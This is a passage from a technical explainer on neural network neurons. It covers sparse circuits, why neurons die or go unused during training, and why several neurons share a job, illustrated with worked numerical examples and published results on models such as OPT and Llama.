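Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used a layer's output to the residual stream, where the outgoing weights have already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times larger. Similarly, in the control experiment on VGG16, a tree needed far more features after a rotation had mixed the neurons.

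The circuit needs 200 neurons, far fewer than the counts above, partly because its task is narrower. It only has to separate singular from plural verbs, whereas Granite's 8-billion-parameter model needs about 170,000 neurons per token because it has to predict whatever comes next. The count also depends on the values given to the other neurons. Setting them to their averages preserves signals that all the test sentences share, such as a signal that a verb is due, while setting them to zero removes those signals.

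In a second task, Arora and colleagues asked the model for "the capital of the state containing Dallas". They found 257 neurons with large estimated effects and picked out 23 with particularly informative descriptions. Suppressing a group linked to Texas made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single neuron linked to capitals switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

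They excluded 12 neurons from these circuits by hand because they were active in every data set and at many positions. Such neurons may well be necessary, but they reveal little about any particular question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, where setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. Counts based on zeroing, including Goodfire's, can therefore include neurons that supply a constant the model relies on but carry no information about the input.

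More than one circuit may be enough to produce a behavior, as with the twins in the four-neuron network. In three other small models, Yavuz took groups of 12 neurons that could switch the answer to a two-step question and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Whenever the full group worked, between one and eight of its neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each switch the answer.

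### One input and all inputs

A network can use a small share of its neurons on each input and still use every neuron on some input. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons might handle 20 kinds of input, using a separate group of 50 neurons for each kind. Each input then uses only 5% of the neurons, but the 20 groups together contain all 1,000, so none is spare.

The same 5% could arise in other ways. Every input might use the same 50 neurons, in which case the other 950 would have no use on these inputs. Or each input might use a random 50. Each input then has a 95% chance of leaving out a given neuron, so the expected number used at least once after n inputs is 1,000 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

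| Inputs so far | Same 50 every time | 20 separate groups in turn | Random 50 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 401 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 642 |
| 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 994 |

All three layers have an activation sparsity of 95%, so an engineer can't use that figure alone to work out how many neurons are safe to prune. The engineer could delete 950 neurons from the first layer without affecting any of these inputs, but deleting one neuron from the layer with separate groups would affect one input in 20. Similarly, a picture passes through at most 5 of the 11 decision nodes in the best Fashion-MNIST tree, but other pictures pass through the other nodes.

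Real networks fall between these cases, and how many neurons they use depends on how varied the inputs are. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran passages from Wikipedia through OPT and found that about half of its neurons were still unused after 150 tokens. If each token used a random 3% of the neurons in every layer, only about 1% would remain unused. Neighboring tokens in a text evidently reuse many of the same neurons, so 150 tokens from one passage are a much weaker test of whether a neuron is unused than 150 tokens from different passages.

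*Polar Sparsity* (2025) takes one token from each of many texts at once and measures the share of neurons that are active on at least one of them. In OPT-66B, a larger model of the same family, this share grows with the number of texts, especially in the deeper layers. It stays low even with many texts in the early layers, where fewer than 1% of neurons are active on an average token.

*Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) reports much less overlap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It measures channels, the individual numbers that a weight matrix takes as input, using a rule that keeps about half of them for each token. One text uses 52% of the channels at a given step, four texts together use 92%, and 64 texts use 99.9%. Four independent random halves would cover about 94%, so the choice of channels changes almost as much between texts as it would by chance.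 This near-total coverage doesn't show that the model needs every channel, because the rule keeps about half of them whether or not the token needs that many.

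## Why do some neurons never activate?

A ReLU neuron is silent on a data set if its weighted sum never rises above zero there. Training may have pushed the sum below zero for every input, or the neuron's updates may have been too small to make it useful. The layer may also have more neurons than its task needs, or the data set may lack the inputs that would activate the neuron. Most current language models use gated units, and neurons that meet the strict definition of "dead" are rare in them. But in one layer of a recent model, 28% of the neurons are nearly silent.

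### How one update can silence a neuron

For example, a ReLU neuron might have two input features that always lie between 0 and 1, weights of 2 and 1, and a bias of 0. For simplicity, its activation is the network's whole output, and the loss is half the squared error. On the training example (1, 1), the neuron outputs 3, but the correct answer is 0.

The error is 3, so gradient descent subtracts 3 × learning rate × input from each weight and 3 × learning rate from the bias. Both inputs are 1 here, so both weights and the bias fall by the same amount.

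| | Weights | Bias | Largest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 and 1 | 0 | 3 |
| After, with a learning rate of 0.1 | 1.7 and 0.7 | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| After, with a learning rate of 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is 1 and all the others are 0, so its maximum is the bias plus the positive weights. With the higher learning rate, the sum is at most −1 for any allowed input, so the neuron is dead.

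The neuron also can't recover on its own. ReLU is flat below zero, so small changes to the incoming weights or the bias don't change the activation, and the gradients for those weights and the bias are zero on every example. An outgoing weight would also have zero gradient, because its gradient is proportional to the activation. Weight decay doesn't help either. Shrinking the weights and the bias in proportion keeps the sum negative, and shrinking only the weights leaves the bias at −1.5.

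*Synaptic Stripping* (2023) names large updates, caused by high learning rates or momentum, as perhaps the most common reason that neurons die. Momentum moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so a neuron can keep drifting after its gradient has vanished. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a single ReLU neuron and shows that strong momentum makes its weights and bias oscillate, which can carry them into the dead region. In the paper's experiments, shrinking the range of the target outputs killed more neurons only when training used momentum.

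Neurons become inactive, or die, more easily than they revive. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained the image classifier ResNet-18 and saw a sudden rise in dead neurons early in training, few of which recovered. To find out why, they replaced the training updates in small networks with noise. Noise taken from the gradients killed about as many neurons as ordinary training. Random noise added to every weight killed far fewer, presumably because it also changed the weights of dead neurons and could reactivate them. Higher learning rates, smaller batches of examples and stronger penalties on the weights increased the number of dead neurons.

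### How a silent neuron can recover

The dead neuron in the example still has a weight of 0.5 on its first input. Suppose this input comes from an earlier layer, and training changes that layer until the input can reach 4. On (4, 0), the sum is 0.5 × 4 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron fires and its weights have a gradient again.

Not every neuron can recover this way. If a neuron's bias and weights are all negative and its inputs come from other ReLU neurons, which never output negative numbers, no change in the earlier layer can raise the sum above zero. A neuron that takes in raw pixels has no earlier layer that could change its inputs. In a transformer, however, even the first layer of neurons comes after components that training keeps changing.

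*Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) observes that ReLU neurons are often inactive at individual training steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a transformer language model with six layers of 32,768 ReLU neurons each. In the last layer, 12.5% of the neurons were inactive throughout the first batch of 8,192 tokens, and nearly all of these later became active. In the first layer, 3% were inactive at the start, and almost none of them recovered. These results fit the idea that earlier layers revive inactive neurons by changing their inputs, since the last layer has five layers below it. However, some of the neurons that recovered may have fired on other batches and so received gradients in the ordinary way.

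### Smooth activation functions

GELU and Swish (also called SiLU) turn negative sums into small negative numbers instead of zeros. Their slopes there are rarely zero either, so the neuron's weights keep changing. A neuron that uses either function outputs exactly zero only if its sum is zero or so negative that the computer rounds the result to zero, which hardly ever happens on every input in a data set.

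A neuron that uses the Swish activation function can still be almost inactive. When its weighted input sum is −10, Swish outputs about −0.0005 and has a similarly small slope, so a neuron whose sums are all near −10 or lower contributes almost nothing and learns very slowly. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues counted neurons whose activations stayed within 0.01 of zero on the whole training set, and found that these also accumulate in networks with Swish.

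### Dead neurons in OPT

The best-known count of dead neurons in language models comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024). It covers OPT, an older family of ReLU models, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The test data contained over 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, program code, legal texts, medical abstracts and mathematics problems. A neuron counted as dead if its activation was zero on every token.

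In some layers in the first half of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead, while the second half had none. Larger models generally had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often.

The 350-million-parameter model was the exception, with no dead neurons. Unlike the others, it normalizes the residual stream after each block instead of before. So the number of dead neurons depends on design details as well as model size.

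Many of the living neurons in the early layers were highly specialized. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the times one of them appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Each typically responded to variants of one word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms. The detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered mostly different tokens, so together they covered more than 10,000. Other neurons responded to particular sequences of two or three tokens.

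Over 80% of the token detectors had output vectors that pointed away from the tokens that triggered them. A token detector therefore tends to remove the current token's identity from the residual stream while promoting tokens that might come next.

Voita and colleagues suggest that the dead neurons and the detectors share an explanation. Early layers deal largely with words and short phrases, which are limited in number, so a wide layer can have neurons dedicated to many of them and still have some left over. Later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons. This would also explain how a network can have spare neurons in one layer and superposition in another. The explanation fits the trend with size, but they compared finished models and didn't vary layer width alone.

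### Counts in gated models

Newer models look very different. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted dead neurons in the first, middle and last layers of several models, using five sets of text that included film reviews and reading-comprehension questions. They counted a neuron as dead if its activation function's output stayed at exactly zero for ReLU, or between −0.1 and 0.1 for smooth functions, on all the data.

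| Model | Type of neuron | Dead in first layer | Dead in middle layer | Dead in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU, not gated | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SwiGLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SwiGLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B) | SwiGLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Phi-2 has a smooth activation function but almost as many dead neurons in its first layer as OPT, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the low counts in the other models. Gating might explain them, but these models also differ in their training data and in many other ways. Three layers are also a small sample, since the dead neurons in OPT are spread over the first half of the network.

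Some recent models have returned to activation functions that output exact zeros. Nemotron-H-8B uses squared ReLU, and *BitSparse* reports that about 93% of its activations are zero on average. The strict definition of a dead neuron therefore still applies to some current models, although the 93% figure isn't a count of dead neurons.

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* combined gated units with ReLU and an L1 penalty on the activations. At its recommended penalty, more than 30% of neurons were dead, meaning they never fired during a training step of about a million tokens. Most of these neurons died within the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps.

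### Neurons that training neglects

A neuron in a gated model can also become nearly silent if its updates stay too small. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) traced this problem to Muon, an increasingly popular optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates).

Muon arranges a layer's recent average gradients in a matrix, with one row per neuron and one column per input feature. It then rescales the matrix so that the update is equally strong in every direction the matrix covers. With two neurons and one input, Muon divides the column of gradients by its length. Gradients of 3 and 0.03 become updates of about 1 and 0.01, so the second neuron's weight changes by a hundredth as much as the first's. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so it would change both weights by about the same amount if the gradients were steady.

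If a layer has as many neurons as inputs, the Muon optimizer gives every neuron an update of the same length. If it has more neurons than inputs, as most ordinary layers do, only the sum of the squared lengths is fixed, at the number of inputs, so some neurons can get almost no update. Those neurons then contribute little, so their gradients stay small and they keep getting small updates.

Dewulf and colleagues looked for dead neurons in two published models that were trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if its share of the update was below 1% of the average and its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median, criteria they chose because the models use gated units. In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons (1.1%) were dead, nearly all in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 2,340 of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer (28%)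 were dead. The later layers are mixtures of small experts, each with fewer neurons than inputs, and they found no dead neurons there, as their explanation predicts.

They also trained their own models with updates of equal length for every neuron. The dead neurons disappeared, and in a model with 340 million parameters the loss fell from 2.591 to 2.561. This is good evidence that the dead neurons were a failure of training, because the model improved when they received proper updates. But equalizing the updates also changes how the other neurons learn, which may account for some of the improvement.

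At 1.1 billion parameters, the full Aurora method raised the average score on eight tests from 56.0% to 57.2%. Almost all of the gain came from one test of general knowledge. Aurora's advantage over Muon in training loss is more informative here, because it grew as the layers got wider and more neurons shared the same total update.

### Switching off silent neurons during training

If a silent neuron is surplus, removing it for the rest of training should cost nothing. Wild and Anderson tested this on their six-layer transformer. At step 50,000 of 1 million, they recorded which neurons were active anywhere in one batch of 8,192 tokens. About 30% were not, or some 59,000 neurons across the network. They then held those neurons at zero for all the remaining steps. (The paper calls this the final 90% of training, but 50,000 steps out of 1 million leave 95%.)

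Runs with and without the mask showed "no statistical difference" in accuracy. The paper gives no final losses or accuracy figures for these runs, so readers can't tell whether the mask made the model slightly worse. The result is still striking because the mask came from a single batch, and more text would probably have activated some of the neurons it removed. In the last layer, about 58% of the neurons fired somewhere in a sequence of 512 tokens, and about 96% fired somewhere in a batch of 16 sequences.

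When Wild and Anderson switched off a random set of the same size instead, performance collapsed. About 70% of a random set would have been active neurons, so it clearly matters which neurons are switched off. Surprisingly, the remaining neurons couldn't compensate in 950,000 further steps. Wild and Anderson don't report how far performance fell.

Another of their experiments is evidence against the obvious explanation, that the layers were about 30% too wide. They trained a model, counted the neurons that each layer still used at the end, and then trained a new model whose layers had that many neurons. If the first model had used exactly the neurons it needed, the second should have used nearly all of its own. Instead, its layers left similar shares unused. The first layer had shrunk from 32,768 neurons to 7,455, and the new model used only 1,364 of them. The new model also performed substantially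 worse.

So the spare neurons were needed at the start but not after 50,000 steps. Wild and Anderson suggest that only some of a layer's random starting weights suit what the layer has to learn. On this view, a wider layer gives training more neurons to select from, and those not selected are unnecessary afterwards.

Wild and Anderson also doubt that neurons die by accident, because few went silent in the first 8,000 steps, which included the peak learning rate, and many did soon afterward. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first. If the curve covered the whole run, the rate at step 50,000 was still above 99% of its peak, so neurons were dying while updates were about as large as ever.

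The runs with other learning rates give mixed evidence. At a peak rate of 0.001, 77% of the network's neurons were in use, compared with 70% at 0.003. But the model trained at the higher rate was the most accurate, even though it had the most unused neurons.

Reviving dead neurons doesn't always help. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* mixed random noise into the gate weights of dead neurons after every training step. This almost eliminated dead neurons, but the loss barely changed (2.298 instead of 2.297), and average accuracy on seven tasks rose only from 46.2% to 46.6%. The average number of neurons firing per token stayed the same. The L1 penalty discourages activity, which may be why the extra neurons helped so little. The models trained with Muon had no such penalty and did benefit.

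### Inputs missing from the data

A working neuron may never activate because the test data lacks the right input. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that their dead neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. The token detectors make this plausible, since a detector for an uncommon word would look dead in any text without that word. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of content. These would look dead in an analysis that discarded the opening tokens.

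Dewulf and colleagues tested whether neurons seemed dead only because the data lacked the inputs that activate them. They repeated their count on four datasets, two of web text, one of program code and one of mathematics. About 99.8% of the dead neurons in Rnj-1 were the same on all four. If these neurons specialized in code or mathematics, they should have activated on the matching data.

The comparison can't rule out much rarer triggers, because Dewulf and colleagues score each neuron by the square root of its average squared activation. A neuron that fires on one token in a million, at 20 times the typical strength for its layer, and is silent otherwise would score 20 × √(1/1,000,000) = 0.02, or 2% of the typical value. That is below the 5% cutoff, so the neuron could count as dead on all four collections even if its trigger appeared in every one.

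## Why do several neurons do the same job?

Neurons probably share jobs mainly because training strengthens every neuron that helps, and the usual training methods do little to remove the extra neurons once the network has learned the job. Weight decay does not explain the sharing, because it neither encourages nor discourages it in ReLU networks and discourages it in the gated networks used in most current language models.

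### Copies, combinations and backups

Two neurons are duplicates if their activations rise and fall together. This is usually measured by the correlation between their activations over a data set, which is 1 for perfect duplicates and near 0 for unrelated neurons. Correlation ignores the outgoing weights, so perfectly correlated neurons can still push the output in opposite directions, as the pair with weights of 6 and −4 did in the first section.

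In a layer with thousands of neurons, some pairs will correlate by chance. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) corrected for this while searching for neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly rotating the other model's neurons. In one medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons beat this baseline by more than 0.5. The same measure can also find duplicates within a single model.

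Correlation between pairs misses neurons that are combinations of several others. Here is a layer with three ReLU neurons and four inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Neuron 1: ReLU(x₁) | Neuron 2: ReLU(x₂) | Neuron 3: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of only 0.71 with neuron 3. But neuron 3 is exactly the sum of the other two on these inputs, so an engineer can delete it and add its outgoing weights to theirs. This is linear redundancy, which is what Casper and colleagues mean by redundancy. They measure it by counting the linearly independent neurons in a layer, which here is two. Exact sums are rare in trained networks, so in practice they use principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of the activations that vary most.

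A backup is harder to find because it may do nothing until something else breaks. Suppose neuron A outputs x, a neuron B in the next layer outputs ReLU(x − A), and the network adds the two together. While A works, B outputs ReLU(x − x) = 0 and the total is x. If we ablate A, B outputs x and the total is still x. On ordinary data B looks dead and correlates with nothing. To discover its job, we have to remove A and measure B again. *The Hydra Effect* describes this kind of compensation between larger components.

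### Wider networks have more to spare

Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at five widths, from a quarter to four times the standard number of units per layer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved as the networks got wider. To measure how many units were prunable, they silenced random sets of units and counted how many test pictures kept the same label.

They summarize the results by a gain, the factor by which prunability or redundancy grows when the network's width doubles. A gain of 2 means that it grows in proportion to the width. For example, if 10 of a layer's 100 units were prunable and the gain were 3.5, a layer of 200 would have 35 prunable units, and the share would rise from 10% to 17.5%.

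| Networks trained on ImageNet | Gain in prunability | Gain in redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and Inception-v3 | 3.15 to 3.86 | 1.79 to 2.20 |
| Individual parts of ResNet18 | 3.06 to 4.08 | 1.92 to 2.37 |

The number of prunable units therefore grew much faster than the networks did, while the number of redundant units grew roughly in proportion to network size. Casper and colleagues show that in networks with random, untrained weights, both quantities grow in proportion to width. So training seems to have added little to the growth in redundancy on ImageNet, but it clearly added to the growth in prunability.

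A second experiment gave different results. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets, an older kind of image classifier, on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, and varied only the width and the size of the random starting weights. With small starting weights, wider networks were much more resistant to the removal of random units, and their units were only slightly more correlated. With large starting weights, correlations rose a lot with width and resistance rose much less. So the effect of extra width can depend on the starting weights, even when the architecture and data are the same.

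Casper and colleagues used no dropout, weight decay or other explicit regularization in these AlexNets, so neurons can become redundant without these methods.

### Random subsets of a layer

If many neurons carry overlapping signals, a task should need only some of them. Dalvi and colleagues found this in 2020 for two early language models, BERT and XLNet. They pooled the neurons from all layers of each model, used a feature-selection method to choose a much smaller set, and still got good performance on language tasks. But they chose those neurons for being useful, so the result doesn't show whether other neurons would have done as well.

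In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied the penultimate layer, the last layer before classification, in image models trained on ImageNet. For each new task, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes one weighted sum per class, on the activations of a random subset of the layer's neurons and compared it with a probe trained on the whole layer. With a random 20% of the neurons in a ResNet50's penultimate layer, the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the full layer's. Different random subsets gave almost the same accuracy, so no particular neurons were essential.

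Nanda and colleagues also report the share of neurons they could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy. Multiplying the remaining share by the layer's width gives roughly the number of neurons that were enough for that accuracy.

| Model | Neurons in the layer | Enough for CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Enough for Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 192 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 256 |
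| Wide ResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 1,024 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,638 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 819 |

For CIFAR-10, one or two hundred randomly chosen neurons were enough, whether the layer had 384 neurons or 4,096. The widest layer has a larger share of surplus neurons mostly because it is wider. When Nanda and colleagues retrained a model with a narrower final layer, the surplus shrank significantly. The surplus also depends on the task. ResNet50 could lose 90% of its neurons for CIFAR-10 but only 20% for telling flowers apart.

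A random subset of a layer's neurons can be enough to recover its signals even if no two neurons are duplicates. Suppose a layer carries two signals, s and t, and its neurons compute s + t, s − t and 2s + t. Any two of them are enough to work out both signals. Similarly, if the activations of 2,048 neurons are mostly blends of 100 signals, then somewhat more than 100 random neurons will usually recover them. In support of this, Nanda and colleagues found that above a certain size, a random set of k neurons did about as well as the k most informative weighted sums of the whole layer. They were surprised, though, that training methods designed to make neurons less correlated didn't reduce the effect.

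Hada and colleagues did not test a random 17% of VGG16's neurons as a control, but Nanda and colleagues' results make it more plausible that such a group would have carried enough information to classify the pictures. However, Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for each subset, whereas Hada and colleagues passed the masked activations to VGG16's own final layers without retraining. A new probe can learn to use whichever neurons it is given, but VGG16's existing weights were trained to use all of them together. A random subset could therefore contain all the necessary information and still produce wrong answers.

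### Six neurons after "an"

The most detailed study of how neurons share a job in a language model is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026). They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text, without choosing a behavior to study first, and estimated which neurons in each layer most affected the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together in these results more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups, which they call communities.

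One community has six neurons in six layers, from layer 2 to layer 14. After the word "an", these neurons promote words that start with a vowel. For example, the model completes "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential". Setting the six neurons to zero changes its first choice to "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues measured damage by KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention and is zero if they don't change. If the model had been certain of a token, a divergence of d would mean that the token's new probability is e⁻ᵈ, so 0.06 would correspond to 94% and 4.56 to about 1%. The model is rarely certain, so this conversion only gives a sense of scale.

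On 8,000 texts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Shilov and colleagues then kept the six and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, except four that matter for a large share of all texts. The median divergence was only 0.053.

They kept that intervention in place and tested all 64 subsets of the community on 100 texts to see how the six divide the work. The table below gives some of the results.

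| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one neuron makes almost no difference, even the one in layer 14, which does the most on its own. Which neurons remain matters more than how many. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 alone do better than the four left after removing those in layers 5 and 14.

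Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Much of it could come from how a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose six neurons each add 1 point to a vowel word's lead over its only rival. A lead of 6 points gives the word a probability of 99.8%, and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3%, so removing one neuron barely changes the probability. Removing all six lowers it to 50%. If this explanation is right, every neuron would contribute fully to the score, and the redundancy would appear only in the probabilities.

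Only the four spared neurons, the attention heads and the later layers could have made up for a missing member, because all the other neurons in the six layers were already at zero. The community had also already passed tests of its importance on the 100 texts, and the results are averages. If removing a neuron raised the divergence by 1 on one text and had no effect on the other 99, the average would rise by only 0.01, which is within the range for the single removals.

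Not every community works this way. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### The cost of copies under weight decay

Weight decay does not clearly explain this sharing. Its squared penalty would spread a tree node's weight over two nearly identical neurons, but the neurons in that case are already fixed. Inside a network, each copy also needs incoming weights, and weight decay usually penalizes those too.

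For a ReLU neuron without a bias, let u be the square root of the sum of its squared incoming weights, and let v be the same quantity for its outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves the neuron's effect unchanged, so the size of its contribution depends on u and v only through their product, p = uv. The penalty, u² + v², is at least 2p because (u − v)² can't be negative, and it equals 2p when u = v.

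If k copies each contribute p/k, each has a weight decay penalty of at least 2p/k. Their total penalty is then at least 2p, the same minimum as for one neuron. With p = 1, a single neuron with u = v = 1 has a penalty of 2. Two copies, each with u = v ≈ 0.71, have a total penalty of 2 × (0.5 + 0.5), which is also 2. Weight decay therefore does not push the network to create or remove copies here.

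A gated neuron has three lists of weights, for the gate sum, the input sum and the output. In an idealized version whose gate behaves like ReLU, the contribution is the product of all three lengths, p = guv. The penalty g² + u² + v² is smallest when the lengths are equal, at p^(1/3) each, and its minimum is 3p^(2/3). The cost of k copies is

k × 3(p/k)^(2/3) = k^(1/3) × 3p^(2/3)

so it rises with the number of copies.

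| Copies | ReLU, cost at p = 1 | Idealized gated, cost at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.78 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |

Real gates use Swish, whose shape changes when the gate weights shrink, so copies can't always use smaller gates. This doesn't lower the penalty for copying. If every copy needs a gate of the same length g, each extra copy adds g² to the penalty.

GELU neurons, such as those in GPT-2, can be an exception. GELU's shape changes with scale, so a job may require a particular incoming length. If that length is 1 and p = 4, a single neuron needs an outgoing length of 4, which gives a weight decay penalty of 1 + 16 = 17. Four copies with outgoing lengths of 1 have a total penalty of 4 × (1 + 1) = 8, so weight decay would favor sharing in this case.

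Llama-3.1-8B has gated neurons, so if the six neurons that follow "an" were equal copies, their total weight-decay penalty would be about 1.8 times that of one neuron doing the whole job. This figure is only a rough guide, because the six aren't equal and sit in different layers, but weight decay is unlikely to be the reason there are six.

### Dropout, starting weights and near-copies

Dropout favors sharing a job among several neurons. It sets a random subset of activations to zero at each training step, so a job that depends on one neuron sometimes fails completely. Suppose a job needs a signal of 1, and dropout removes each neuron 10% of the time and scales up the rest to keep the average right. A single neuron then gives a signal of 0 or 1.11, with a variance of 0.11. If six neurons each supply a sixth of the signal, the variance is only 0.019. With a squared-error loss, this variance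 adds to the loss, so training favors using six neurons over one. But the AlexNets that Casper and colleagues trained without dropout still developed redundant units.

Random starting weights are a more general explanation. Suppose two neurons always have an activation of 1, their outgoing weights start at 0.1 and 0.3, and the correct total is 1. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because the neurons share the same activation and error. It stops when the error reaches zero, with the weights at 0.4 and 0.6. Either neuron could have produced the total alone, but both were slightly useful at the start, so both weights grew, and with no error left, training removes neither neuron.

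The AlexNet experiment supports this explanation, since changing only the starting weights changed how much redundancy developed. The comparison of five GPT-2 models gives weaker support. The models had the same architecture and training data, but only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models, so how a network divides work among its neurons seems to depend heavily on its starting weights.

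Some apparent duplicates may also have different jobs on rare inputs. Suppose one neuron fires with a strength of 1 on 1% of tokens, and another fires at the same strength on those tokens and on one further token in every 10,000. Their correlation is 0.995, so almost any test would classify them as copies, but over 100 million tokens the second neuron fires about 10,000 times without the first.

### Too few neurons and too many

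Superposition is the hypothesis that concepts share neurons because there are more concepts than neurons. It seems to conflict with redundancy, since a network that is short of neurons shouldn't use several of them for the same job.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied the idea in small networks that compress a list of concepts into fewer numbers and then recover it. The simplest case stores two concepts, a and b, in the single number h = a − b, and recovers them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only a is present, h is 1, and if only b is present, h is −1, so the network recovers either one correctly. If both are present, h is 0 and the network recovers neither. When each concept appears independently on 1% of inputs, both appear together on only one input in 10,000, so storing two concepts in one number can be worth the occasional error.

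Spare neurons and shared neurons can coexist if they are in different places. Voita and colleagues suggested that early layers have neurons to spare while later layers have too few. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, instead places the division between the neurons and the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, which communicate through a stream of only 4,096 numbers, so the stream needs much more compression. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Another argument is that a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts finds fewer active parts than there are neurons. These arguments apply to models at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need superposition.

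The two can also coexist in the same neurons. If a concept is spread evenly over 100 neurons, removing one loses only 1% of the concept's signal, and each neuron looks dispensable. But each may also carry 1% of the signal for many other concepts. So the fact that any one neuron can be removed safely is poor evidence that a layer has unused capacity.

### The 2026 dispute over superposition

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence was neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already warned against treating the two as the same.

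Cammarata first questions a famous circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in the image classifier InceptionV1. A car detector appeared to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the signal there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

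Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new one. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the new layer should have been hard to interpret too. Across a 300-fold range of model sizes, smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars.

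This suggests that, in the results from Casper and colleagues, some of the units that become removable as a network widens may be specialists rather than copies. If a network has neurons for ten kinds of car, silencing one will seldom change the network's label for a random picture.

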